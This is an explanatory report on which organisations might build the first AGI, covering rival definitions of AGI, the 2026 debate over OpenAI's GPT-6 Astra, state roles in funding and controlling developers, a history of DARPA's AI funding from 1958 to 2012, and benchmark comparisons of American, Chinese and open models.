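# Who will build the first AGI: companies, governments and military programmes, and how funding shifts when AGI looks feasible

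## What it means to build the first AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese firm DeepSeek have said they intend to build it, according to *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Governments buy from such companies, regulate them and fund their own research. Which kind of organisation builds AGI first matters because the builder decides, at least at first, what the system does, who else may have it and how much to test it before release.

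Forecasters mostly expect a company to build the first AGI. On Metaculus, a site where members of the public submit probabilities, the 2026 estimates were 87% that the research group behind the first AGI will be part of a for-profit corporation and 11% that it will be part of a government project. Only 129 people had answered the first question and 97 the second, possibly before the newest models came out. A bigger problem is that people define "AGI" in several ways, and which group counts as first can depend on the definition. A research group can also be part of a corporation while a government funds it or makes its decisions.

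### Three definitions

One of the earliest definitions of AGI comes from a paper about arms races, Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud worried mainly about molecular manufacturing, in which machines assemble products atom by atom and can also build copies of themselves. He saw advanced AI as a second route to the same danger, a war economy that runs without people. He defined AGI as systems, conscious or not, that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason from it, and can be used in place of a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence and planning a battle.

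OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI by economic value, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is a lower bar than "essentially any", though "outperform" is a higher one than "usable". Only paid work counts, so a system could meet this definition and be no use to an army. It's also unclear whether physical work such as bricklaying counts. METR avoids that problem by limiting its definition to non-physical work, which must be done at expert level and include projects that last months.

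Metaculus needs a definition of AGI that can settle a bet. The easier of its two AGI questions, now labelled "weakly general AI", had four conditions in the older wording of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A single system had to pass a Turing test (conversing so that judges take it for a person) at the level of the Loebner Prize chatbot contest, score 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

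The harder question, whose text Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces for a prediction market, also has four:

- a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask the machine;
- the assembly of a 1:8 scale model of a 1979-era Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, by a robot working from written instructions;
- at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a broad set of exam questions;
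- 90% of interview-level programming problems solved at the first attempt.

The forecasters' median dates were September 2027 for the easier question and November 2030 for the harder one, so the choice of wording moves the forecast for the "first AGI" by about three years. Both questions date a system from its first public description, which matters for military programmes. If an intelligence agency kept an AGI secret for four years, the system would be recorded four years late, and a company might well have been recorded as first by then.

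### Is GPT-6 Astra the first AGI?

How to define AGI became a practical question on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes the exchange as proof that AGI has become a marketing term. The contract was OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, that agreement used a fourth definition of AGI, namely AI that can create $100 billion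 in profits.

Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that Astra had reached AGI after training on 100,000 of his company's chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). But Huang had already declared AGI achieved on a podcast in March (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). Brockman reposted the September claim and said the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one" (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). So even the people who think AGI is here have not given a clear date for its arrival.

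Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. He said Astra meets one or two of the ten requirements on his own list. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* replies that several of the ten look more like requirements for superintelligence, AI that greatly surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task, and that critics who ask for that are changing the standard. Forrester has a point about the list, but that doesn't show that Astra meets a reasonable standard for AGI. Judging that requires going through the definitions.

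Astra has its strongest claim to being AGI under the definition in OpenAI's charter. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides that definition into breadth and autonomy, and finds the clearest progress in autonomy. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows of several steps. These scores are high by past standards, but the charter measures AGI against human performance, and the percentages alone don't show how well humans would do on the same tests.

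ARC-AGI-3, a much-quoted test, does have a human baseline. It drops a model into small game-like worlds without instructions, and human testers solve essentially all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the foundation's standard software wrapper and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. After the launch, the 99.9% was widely compared with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the previous model had used the standard wrapper. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large jump. ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra is AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that evidence for calling it AGI is lacking so far. If AGI means nearly all cognitive tasks, Knoop seems right, because closed, rule-bound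 games are a narrow sample of those tasks.

Astra is not close to formally passing the harder Metaculus question. The demonstrations Axios describes all take place on a screen. Astra drew an animated car transmission in design software, but the question requires a robot that puts a car together. The developer could also settle the question by stating confidently that its system meets all four conditions, but Brockman's remarks did not include such a statement. Gubrud's definition is even harder to apply, because armed forces are best placed to find out whether a model can plan a battle and have little reason to publish the answer.

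The three definitions give different answers. Under a generous reading of the charter, OpenAI built the first AGI in September 2026. No system has yet met the Metaculus definition. No publicly known system meets Gubrud's, and the first to do so could be a military system that outsiders learn about years later. Gubrud partly expected this ambiguity, because he thought real systems would develop unevenly, take unexpected forms and never pass through a neat stage of human equivalence.

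### Developer, funder and controller

"Build" is as slippery as "AGI", and three separate parties can hide in it.

The developer is the organisation whose staff train the system and hold its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model if they have enough compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Axios reported that OpenAI used more than 100,000 specialised chips at a site in Texas to train Astra. Compute on this scale is scarce, so there are only a handful of frontier companies, which train models at or near the best measured capability.

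The funder is whoever pays, whether as an investor, customer, grant-giver or owner. The controller is whoever can make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment: what to train, which safeguards to add, when to release the system and to whom, which uses to allow, and when to switch it off. A state counts as a controller if it can make half of these decisions in a joint project, even if a company owns the patents, but not if it only exercises ordinary regulation.

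The 50% test is rough because it counts all decisions equally, though the decision to hand a model to an army may matter more than a hundred others. Under the test, a system would also have no controller if three partners each made a third of the decisions. Still, the test separates the developer from the controller, which the forecasts do not. The 87% on Metaculus is a forecast about the developer, so it is compatible with a future in which the state takes over most decisions while the company is still credited as the developer.

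States can relate to a developer in five main ways.

| Role of the state | What it does | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Buys a model or access to one | Its own uses, within the seller's terms |
| Patron | Pays for research before a product exists | The aims of the work, and whether it goes on |
| Partner | Brings staff, data, compute or security, and shares decisions | Whatever the agreement reserves for it |
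| Regulator | Sets rules and punishes breaches | What the developer may not do |
| Owner | Holds the organisation, or most of it | In principle, everything |

Most states play several of these roles at once, and their formal roles are a poor guide to their influence. A customer that provides half of a company's revenue may have more influence than an owner who leaves decisions to the managers. The AI Now Institute describes the US government under both Biden and Trump as the "chief enabler" of American AI firms, through investment, executive authority and a decision not to regulate. This support gives the government little say over what the firms build.

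### Hard cases

The University of California ran Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory where physicists designed the first atomic bombs, under contract to the US government. The university was the developer on paper, but the government controlled the project because it owned and funded the laboratory, chose the goal and decided what to do with the result. An AGI laboratory on this model would be a government project regardless of who employed its staff.

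ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, is a less clear case. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built it during the Second World War under a contract with the US Army, which wanted firing tables for its guns. The engineers made most of the design choices, but the army probably passes the 50% test because it paid for the machine, decided what it was for and used it. The army did not own the know-how, though, and the two lead designers left the university and started a computer company. A state that funded AGI this way would have to ask who keeps the weights and where the staff can go next.

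Suppose a company sells a model to an army, which secretly trains it further on classified data until it crosses whatever threshold is used for AGI. The company did nearly all the work, but the army's staff did the last part and hold the only copy of the finished weights, so the army is both the system's developer and its controller. If the model instead runs on the company's servers, the company can see how the army uses it and can cut off access, so the two share control. In either case, public forecasts would miss the event.

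A state that can stop a company but not direct it is a regulator with a veto. A veto covers only one decision, though an important one, so it fails the test on its own. But an agency that can refuse a release can also set conditions for approving it, and after enough rounds of this it is writing the specification. In September 2026 the United States did not yet have even a veto. The government's review of Astra before its release was voluntary and expressly not a clearance, and Europe had no pre-release check, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

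No single actor controls an openly released model. Once a developer publishes the weights online, any state with the hardware can run them, alter them and remove the safeguards. The developer, who made every decision up to the release, makes almost none afterwards. How much each state gains then depends on its compute, since a country that can run a million copies gets far more from the same model than one that can run a hundred.

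### Does it matter who is first?

The argument for yes is that AI could speed up AI research. METR lists this as something that could accelerate progress towards AGI, and Gubrud described the mechanism in 1997. A system with human-level general knowledge can work as an engineer on its successor without tiring, and its owner can copy it without having to school each copy for twenty years.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every $T$ months and a rival follows the same path $L$ months behind. At any moment the leader is ahead by a factor of

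$$2^{L/T}$$

If AI capability doubles every twelve months, a developer with a six-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival, a gap the rival can tolerate. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead makes the developer 64 times as capable. Gubrud applied this reasoning to self-copying factories, where each generation a country falls behind roughly doubles the factor by which it is outnumbered.

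Several things could prevent this. Growth of that kind runs into limits (for AI, chips and electricity), and the others catch up with a leader who hits them first. The speed-up may also be too slow. Metaculus forecasters put the median time from weak AGI to superintelligence at about 28 months, with a range from eight months to nearly ten years. At the median, a rival six months behind would have its own AGI long before the leader reached superintelligence. Rivals do seem close. Axios noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's launch.

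Followers can also take shortcuts by reading published methods, hiring away the leader's staff or training on the leader's outputs, and a thief who copies the weights gets the whole result of the training run. Gubrud argued that being slightly later is much cheaper than being early, so countries that could never afford a Manhattan Project may arrive soon after the one that could. He gave a winner "at most a few years" to use its advantage. He also doubted that a democracy would use it to start an unprovoked war against a large and resourceful country, even if that country had lost its nuclear weapons.

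Gubrud concluded that a decisive lead was implausible. He expected an arms race anyway, because each state would fear that a rival might gain such a lead.

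## Military funding of AI research from 1958 to 2012

The United States created the main funder of early AI research, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), out of fear of the Soviet Union. The Soviets launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957, and the US Department of Defense had set up ARPA by 7 February 1958, according to a timeline by the history site Station HYPO. Congress added "Defense" to the name in 1972, making it DARPA. The agency supplied most American funding for AI from the 1960s to the 1990s, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of public support for computing.

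AI did not begin as a military project. The Rockefeller Foundation provided $7,500 for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name, and researchers at IBM and Bell Laboratories helped to organise it. IBM could have become AI's patron, but around 1960 an internal report recommended strongly against broad support for the field. But the US Air Force had paid for the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic and which many people regard as the first successful AI program.

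### Grants with few conditions

In 1962 ARPA opened an office for computer research under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people and computers to think in partnership. *A Protean Technology* (Everett, 2018) dates the agency's AI work from 1963, when Licklider funded Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The project had about $2.3 million a year and spent roughly a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives.

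According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the office's director and a few programme managers knew the researchers personally, often decided on proposals within weeks, and left the contracting to others. Most of the money went to MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Allen Newell, one of the Logic Theorist's creators, said of ARPA's grants, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with".

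ARPA had little control over the AI research it funded in the 1960s, since it mostly let researchers choose their own problems. Licklider thought their work would still serve the armed forces, because he expected AI to become central to command-and-control systems. ARPA also had a cosy relationship with the researchers it funded. Licklider seems to have reviewed the Project MAC proposal without outside advice, and he later went to MIT to direct the project. Roland and Shiman found few complaints of favouritism, but they worry that a handful of laboratories with one patron could set the agenda for the field.

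Depending on one funder was also risky for the laboratories. Federal money made up the vast majority of university funding for computing research, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999). If the government cut that funding, the universities had few other sources of money.

### The cuts of 1966 to 1976

Machine translation was the first area to lose its funding. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM had demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of about 250 words, and its makers predicted that the problem would be largely solved within a few years. Defence and intelligence agencies funded another decade of work, then asked for a review. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and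 that the United States had no shortage of translators. Most American funding for machine translation soon ended. A sponsor who can hire people cheaply has little reason to wait for a machine, even if the machine is feasible.

In 1969 Senator Mike Mansfield, who thought the Vietnam War showed that the Defense Department was out of control, attached an amendment to a defence bill that limited the department's basic research. Roland and Shiman describe it as a ban on such research. According to the National Research Council, it allowed basic research that had "direct and apparent" utility for a specific military function. The council's description fits better with what followed, since DARPA went on funding basic research. Congress repealed the amendment a year later, but officials kept behaving as if it were in force. Basic research fell from about 60% of the computing office's budget in the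 early 1970s to 42% in 1980.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematics professor with no background in AI, to survey the field. He reported in 1973 that the field's successes owed more to older disciplines than to AI, and he was especially harsh about robotics. He also argued that programs which solved toy problems would fail on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search grows explosively as problems get larger. British support for AI shrank to a few universities. The US Defense Department set up its own panel, which raised some of the same questions, and DARPA moved money out of robotics.

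George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, asked what was new about every proposal, how to measure its success and what its milestones were. He recalled that a delegation of AI researchers told him to give money to good people and ask no questions. He refused, and he cut speech recognition when he judged that it had missed its targets.

DARPA's speech programme of the 1970s shows how hard it is to hold research to a target. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech. The goal was a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room. A Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the goal and may have exceeded it. But nobody had settled the details of the test at the start, so researchers and managers disagreed about whether the programme had succeeded, and DARPA dropped the planned second phase.

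Military funding for AI tightened partly because of the Mansfield Amendment, which applied to every field that the Pentagon supported, whether or not its researchers had promised too much. Broken promises also played a part, according to a history in Technology's Stories, and they explain the cuts to machine translation. The American cuts were milder than their reputation suggests. The National Research Council finds that DARPA's AI funding for the three big universities did not fall much, though inflation reduced its value. Researchers mainly lost the freedom to choose their own problems.

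### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American response

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason with logic and converse in ordinary language. American researchers saw the project as both a threat and an argument for more funding.

In September 1982, Robert Kahn, who then ran DARPA's computing office, argued that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for big advances, and that the people who could make them had been underfunded in the 1970s. He wrote that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology, and he asked for roughly $650–730 million over six years. He was reluctant to say what the money would produce, or when.

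Kahn's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would never fund Kahn's plan. Cooper wanted military products with deadlines, and he had a colleague rewrite the plan while Kahn was in hospital for an operation in September 1983. The Strategic Computing Initiative, published that October, promised to develop machine intelligence through three applications, one for each military service.

| Application | What it was to do | What DARPA got |
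|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle (army) | Drive 50 km cross-country at up to 60 km/h, inspect a target and report back | A cancelled programme; Carnegie Mellon kept a research vehicle that outdid any predecessor but fell short of the plan |
| Pilot's Associate (air force) | Help a fighter pilot in real time with navigation, communication, tactics and mission planning | Some useful components before cancellation |
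| Battle management (navy) | Help fleet commanders assess their forces and plan operations | Two planning systems, in extensive use by the late 1980s |

The plans for the vehicle required technology far beyond what existed. It was to rely on an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules collected from human specialists. The planners estimated that this system would need about 6,500 rules and have to apply 7,000 a second, when existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle's vision system needed a computer that could run at least 10 billion instructions a second, while ordinary computers ran 30 to 40 million. All the computing hardware had to fit in a box of no more than 15 cubic feet and use less power than an electric kettle.

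Human-level intelligence was much further off. Roland and Shiman cite an estimate that the brain performs $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations a second. The most ambitious speed in Kahn's plan, for specialised signal processors in 1990, was $10^{12}$. Even if every hardware target had been met, the gap would have been

$$\frac{10^{18}}{10^{12}} = 10^{6}$$

so the machines would still have been a million times too slow. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, but one a thousand times lower would still leave a thousandfold gap.

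DARPA's accounts show that it spent just over $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative over eleven budget years, or about $91 million a year, compared with the usually quoted $100 million. Federal spending on AI, including the initiative, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the Defense Department supplied about 84% of the total in both years. About 60% of the initiative's money went to industry, much of it to established defence contractors.

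Strategic Computing ran into trouble early. Kahn, Cooper and the colleague who had rewritten the plan all left in 1985. Congress then passed a law to reduce the federal deficit. President Reagan shielded his missile-defence programme from the resulting cuts, so they fell more heavily on projects like Strategic Computing. The technical problems were worse. DARPA had wanted a general-purpose expert system that any military service could adapt, but its contractors could not make the parts work together. They also could not find a reliable way to turn camera data into a picture of the surroundings.

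Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, cut AI funding because he saw little promise in expert systems. He moved the money to parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors, and these progressed rapidly. His successor restored some of the AI funding, but by then DARPA had replaced the goal of machine intelligence with others, such as weather prediction. Funding for AI therefore fell well before funding for the programme did. Roland and Shiman add that Congress never called for an accounting of the original goal.

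Japan's project did not produce the machines Americans had feared either. It gave Japan better research facilities and more expertise, but the American lead in AI and software grew during the decade. Even some supporters of Strategic Computing later said that the Japanese had been on the wrong track before the United States responded.

### Military seed money and commercial products

The programme's best-known success, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), was a late addition. Military planners used to work out largely by hand which ships and aircraft should carry which units, in what order and by what route, which could take weeks for a major move. DART reduced this to hours and could produce several plans to choose from. In 1990 the US military used it to plan the move of an army corps from Germany to the Persian Gulf. Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART alone repaid everything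 the initiative had spent on AI. The claim is hard to check because it depends on what the slower plan would have cost.

The armed forces both funded and used DART, but more often a company ended up with the product. James and Janet Baker worked on speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon during DARPA's programme of the 1970s, then moved to IBM, and in 1982 founded Dragon Systems. DARPA contracts supported the firm from 1986. In 1997, more than twenty years after DARPA had declined to fund a second phase of the 1970s programme, Dragon released dictation software for ordinary speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. IBM, which had kept working on speech recognition throughout, released its own product within months.

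Siri also grew out of military-funded research. In 2003 DARPA began paying for CALO, an office assistant that was supposed to learn from its user. The research institute SRI led the work, and the army wanted the assistant to help commanders and their staffs. SRI spun off a company called Siri in 2007, and Apple bought it in 2010. The assistant appeared on the iPhone in 2011, where it set alarms and answered questions.

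For driverless vehicles, DARPA switched from funding proposals to awarding prizes for results. In 2004 the best entry covered about seven miles of a desert course of more than 140. The next year five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, with Stanford's first, and in 2007 Carnegie Mellon won a race through mock city streets. Google hired leading members of both teams and started its own driverless-car project in 2009. Congress had set a goal of making a third of the army's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, but the army fell far short.

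American intelligence agencies developed two further ways to fund technology. The CIA set up In-Q-Tel in 1999 as a non-profit investor that takes small stakes in start-ups, so that the agencies can use technology that the companies also sell commercially. One of its early investments was Keyhole, whose mapping software became Google Earth after Google bought the firm. IARPA, which dates from 2006, is more like DARPA and funds high-risk research, including speech recognition and forecasting. Neither gave the state much control over the companies that turned research into products.

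### Early funding or false alarms?

This record can be read in two ways, which lead to different forecasts about AGI. The first is that states pay for a technology while it is too uncertain for investors, and companies take over once they can see a product. The second is that states spend heavily when they wrongly believe the goal is near, often because a rival seems to believe it.

Dragon and Siri are not the only evidence for the value of early funding. The federal share of American spending on computer research fell from about two-thirds in the 1950s to half in 1965 and 15% by 1979, mostly because the industry grew so fast. Cooper toured computer companies to promote Kahn's idea but found them unenthusiastic, and Roland and Shiman suggest that firms prefer research that pays off within three to five years. But companies could also respond to a scare. Partly in response to Japan, nineteen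 of them joined a research consortium that opened in 1983, and they invested $300 million over eight years without a Pentagon programme to direct them.

The main evidence for false alarms is Strategic Computing, which *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) presents as a warning. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that DARPA wrongly believed it was on the "runway", the period when the remaining steps to AGI are clear enough for massive funding to complete them within a few years. This overstates DARPA's sincerity. Kahn thought the field was ready for progress, but he resisted naming products and dates, and Cooper added them because Congress wanted them. Roland and Shiman suspect that the initiative was always "a triumph of packaging over substance". If so, the surge in funding is better evidence of what Congress would pay for than of what the experts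 believed.

The surge was also small by the standards of a national emergency. Levin and Maas put peak spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme at about 0.4% of US economic output. Strategic Computing cost about 0.002%, or one two-hundredth as much. Early funding therefore describes most of the period better. As happened in the 1980s, a rival's announcement can more than double a state's AI budget within four years, even when the rival is not close to success. That episode is little evidence of what a state would do if its own experts agreed that AGI was within reach.

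### Deep learning moves into companies

Expert-system builders had mostly ignored neural networks, the method that eventually worked. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between simple units, and deep learning uses networks with many layers. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network in ImageNet, a contest in recognising the objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, and they had trained it on two graphics cards made for computer games.

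The public money behind this result was mostly civilian and Canadian. Hinton had left the United States in 1987, partly because he disliked the military funding of AI there. Companies responded quickly to the result. Google, which already had its own deep-learning team, bought the three researchers' start-up in 2013, and Facebook hired Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, to run a new laboratory. In January 2014 Google also bought DeepMind, a London start-up founded to build AGI.

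## Companies able to build AGI

Companies have led AI research since the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012, and most forecasters expect one of them to build the first AGI. The argument for that forecast has four premises:

1. AGI will come from scaling up and extending the methods that companies use now.
2. These methods need vast numbers of chips, the electricity to run them, specialist staff and feedback from millions of users.
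3. Only a few companies have all of these.
4. No state can assemble them faster.

There is good evidence that a few companies are well ahead of everyone else, but the evidence for the rest of the argument is more mixed.

### From 72 projects to a handful of companies

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, has twice tried to list every active AGI project in the world. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 45 projects in 30 countries. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 72 in 37 countries. They searched journals, conference proceedings, business databases and code repositories for projects trying to build AGI, and kept those with public evidence of activity in the previous three years.

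The 2020 search was more thorough than the first, so Fitzgerald and colleagues counted the 2017 projects again with the new method. A project can appear in more than one row of the table.

| | 2017, first count | 2017, recounted | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| In for-profit companies | 17 (38%) | 38 (54%) | 45 (63%) |
| In academic institutions | 20 (44%) | 21 (30%) | 15 (21%) |
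| In governments | 4 (9%) | 4 (6%) | 3 (4%) |
| With military links | 10 (22%) | 10 (14%) | 9 (13%) |

Better searching accounts for about two-thirds of the apparent rise in the corporate share from 38% to 63%. Most of the nine projects with military links in 2020 did basic research, often with money from DARPA or the US Navy. One exception was Cyc, a company project that had worked on terrorism analysis for American defence agencies. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that no military was publicly pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but warned that a secret programme would not appear in their data. They could not tell whether 61 of the 72 projects had military links.

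The survey presents its count of 72 projects as a minimum because it relied mainly on English-language searches and on what projects chose to publish. Six of the projects active in 2017 were not publicly known at the time, which suggests that a similar number were hidden in 2020.

For forecasting, the biggest problem with the surveys is their scope. They left out deep-learning groups that did not say they were aiming at AGI, because there were too many to examine one by one. Many of the projects they did include used other methods, such as cognitive architectures (programs modelled on the overall structure of the mind) and brain simulation. The four largest projects in 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain simulations run from Lausanne, Switzerland.

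Deep learning then overtook the other methods, and it works better at larger scale. Ten companies now look like contenders: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and Xiaomi in China. Only OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta (then Facebook) had a project on the 2020 list, and four of the ten did not exist yet, so even a careful count of the field was a poor guide to who would lead it six years later.

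### The leading companies at the end of 2026

Two organisations publish independent scores that cover most of these companies. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines dozens of tests into one scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, publishes an index that gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In October it released a new version with 60% of the weight on tests that are private or have held-out answers, so developers cannot easily train for them.

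The table lists a recent model from each company that has a score. The last column gives Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train one of the company's models, in units of $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations.

| Developer | Epoch AI score | Artificial Analysis score, late 2026 | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 159 (GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026) | 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 66 (GPT-5) |
| Google DeepMind | 157 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) | 60 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | – |
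| Anthropic | 156 (Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026) | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 33 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Meta | 155 (Muse Spark, April 2026) | – | – |
| Moonshot | 152 (Kimi K2.6, April 2026) | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 5.8 (Kimi K2.5) |
| Alibaba | 150 (Qwen 3.6 Max, April 2026) | – | 15 (Qwen3-Max) |
| Zhipu | 150 (GLM-5.1, April 2026) | – | 4.4 (GLM-4.7) |
| xAI | 147 (Grok 4, July 2025) | – | 500 (Grok 4) |
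| DeepSeek | 146 (V3.2, December 2025) | – | 4.2 (V3.2) |

The same three companies lead on both measures. xAI and DeepSeek have released newer models since, so the table understates them.

It is harder to say which of the three is ahead. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic took first place in November with a score of 65. A week later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra second. But the blogger thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads only at its most expensive setting, and that one setting down the leaders tie at 62. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance, but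 judged it bad at software engineering.

Meta and xAI are also still contenders. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests models on the work of a tax adviser, including spotting issues that the client has missed. Meta's best model passed 6% of attempts and xAI's passed 5%, about the same as GPT-6 Astra. The top score was 10.8%, by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Even the best model failed about nine in ten attempts, so it is far from matching people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

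### What the leaders need

Using more compute does not guarantee a company a higher-scoring model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much compute on Grok 4 as OpenAI used on GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored slightly above Grok 4 with just over 1% of Grok 4's compute. Epoch labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but only very large errors would change this conclusion.

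Followers can spend this little partly because the leaders have already found out what works. The estimates also leave out failed experiments and the chips used to serve customers, both of which are very expensive for a leader. So the premise about chips is more convincing for companies trying to stay ahead than for those trying to keep up.

Staff are harder to compare because companies rarely say how many employees work on training models. xAI's history suggests that a newcomer can hire enough such staff. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, and by July 2025 its model Grok 4 scored about as high as o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier.

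Feedback from mass use looks like the weakest part of the premise. Much recent training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success. If a program can check the answers, as it often can in mathematics and coding, this training needs no customers. Users should help more with learning what people want, but OpenAI has many users, and thezvi still complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user meant. Mass use matters more for the revenue that pays for chips.

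### How far Chinese and open models trail

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. It also finds that open models, whose weights are public, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

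Chinese models and open models overlap only partly. OpenAI has released an open model, while Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. One of these is Qwen4-Max, which it launched on 16 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

How far Chinese models lag behind American ones depends heavily on how the lag is measured. Scores rise in jumps as companies release new models, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that one can compare the Chinese model with the next American model above it, compare it with the next one below, or fit smooth curves to both countries' scores and measure the distance between them. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a little more than GPT-5 had in August 2025 and a little less than Gemini 3 Pro had in November 2025.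 It was therefore more than eight months behind when measured against GPT-5, but five months behind when measured against Gemini.

Epoch's own figures for open models raise the same problem. The four-month lag goes with an average gap of 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points takes

$$\frac{8}{14} \times 12 \approx 7 \text{ months}$$

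so the smooth-curve method would give a lag closer to seven months than four.

Other estimates disagree partly because they use different tests. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart, but a percentage gap in scores can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the scores rise. A US government evaluation in May put DeepSeek about eight months behind. In an online discussion of the evaluation, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter suspected that DeepSeek had tuned its model to public tests and did worse on unseen ones. The commenter also offered a less charitable reading, that the American government had found American models to be best on tests that only it can run.

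Artificial Analysis has no such national stake, and its results point the same way. When it launched the new version of its index in October, it reported that the gap between the best model and the best open one had widened from 3 points to 12. Tuning to public tests would explain this, though the new tests may also be harder. The 12-point figure understates the gap because it counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 19 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

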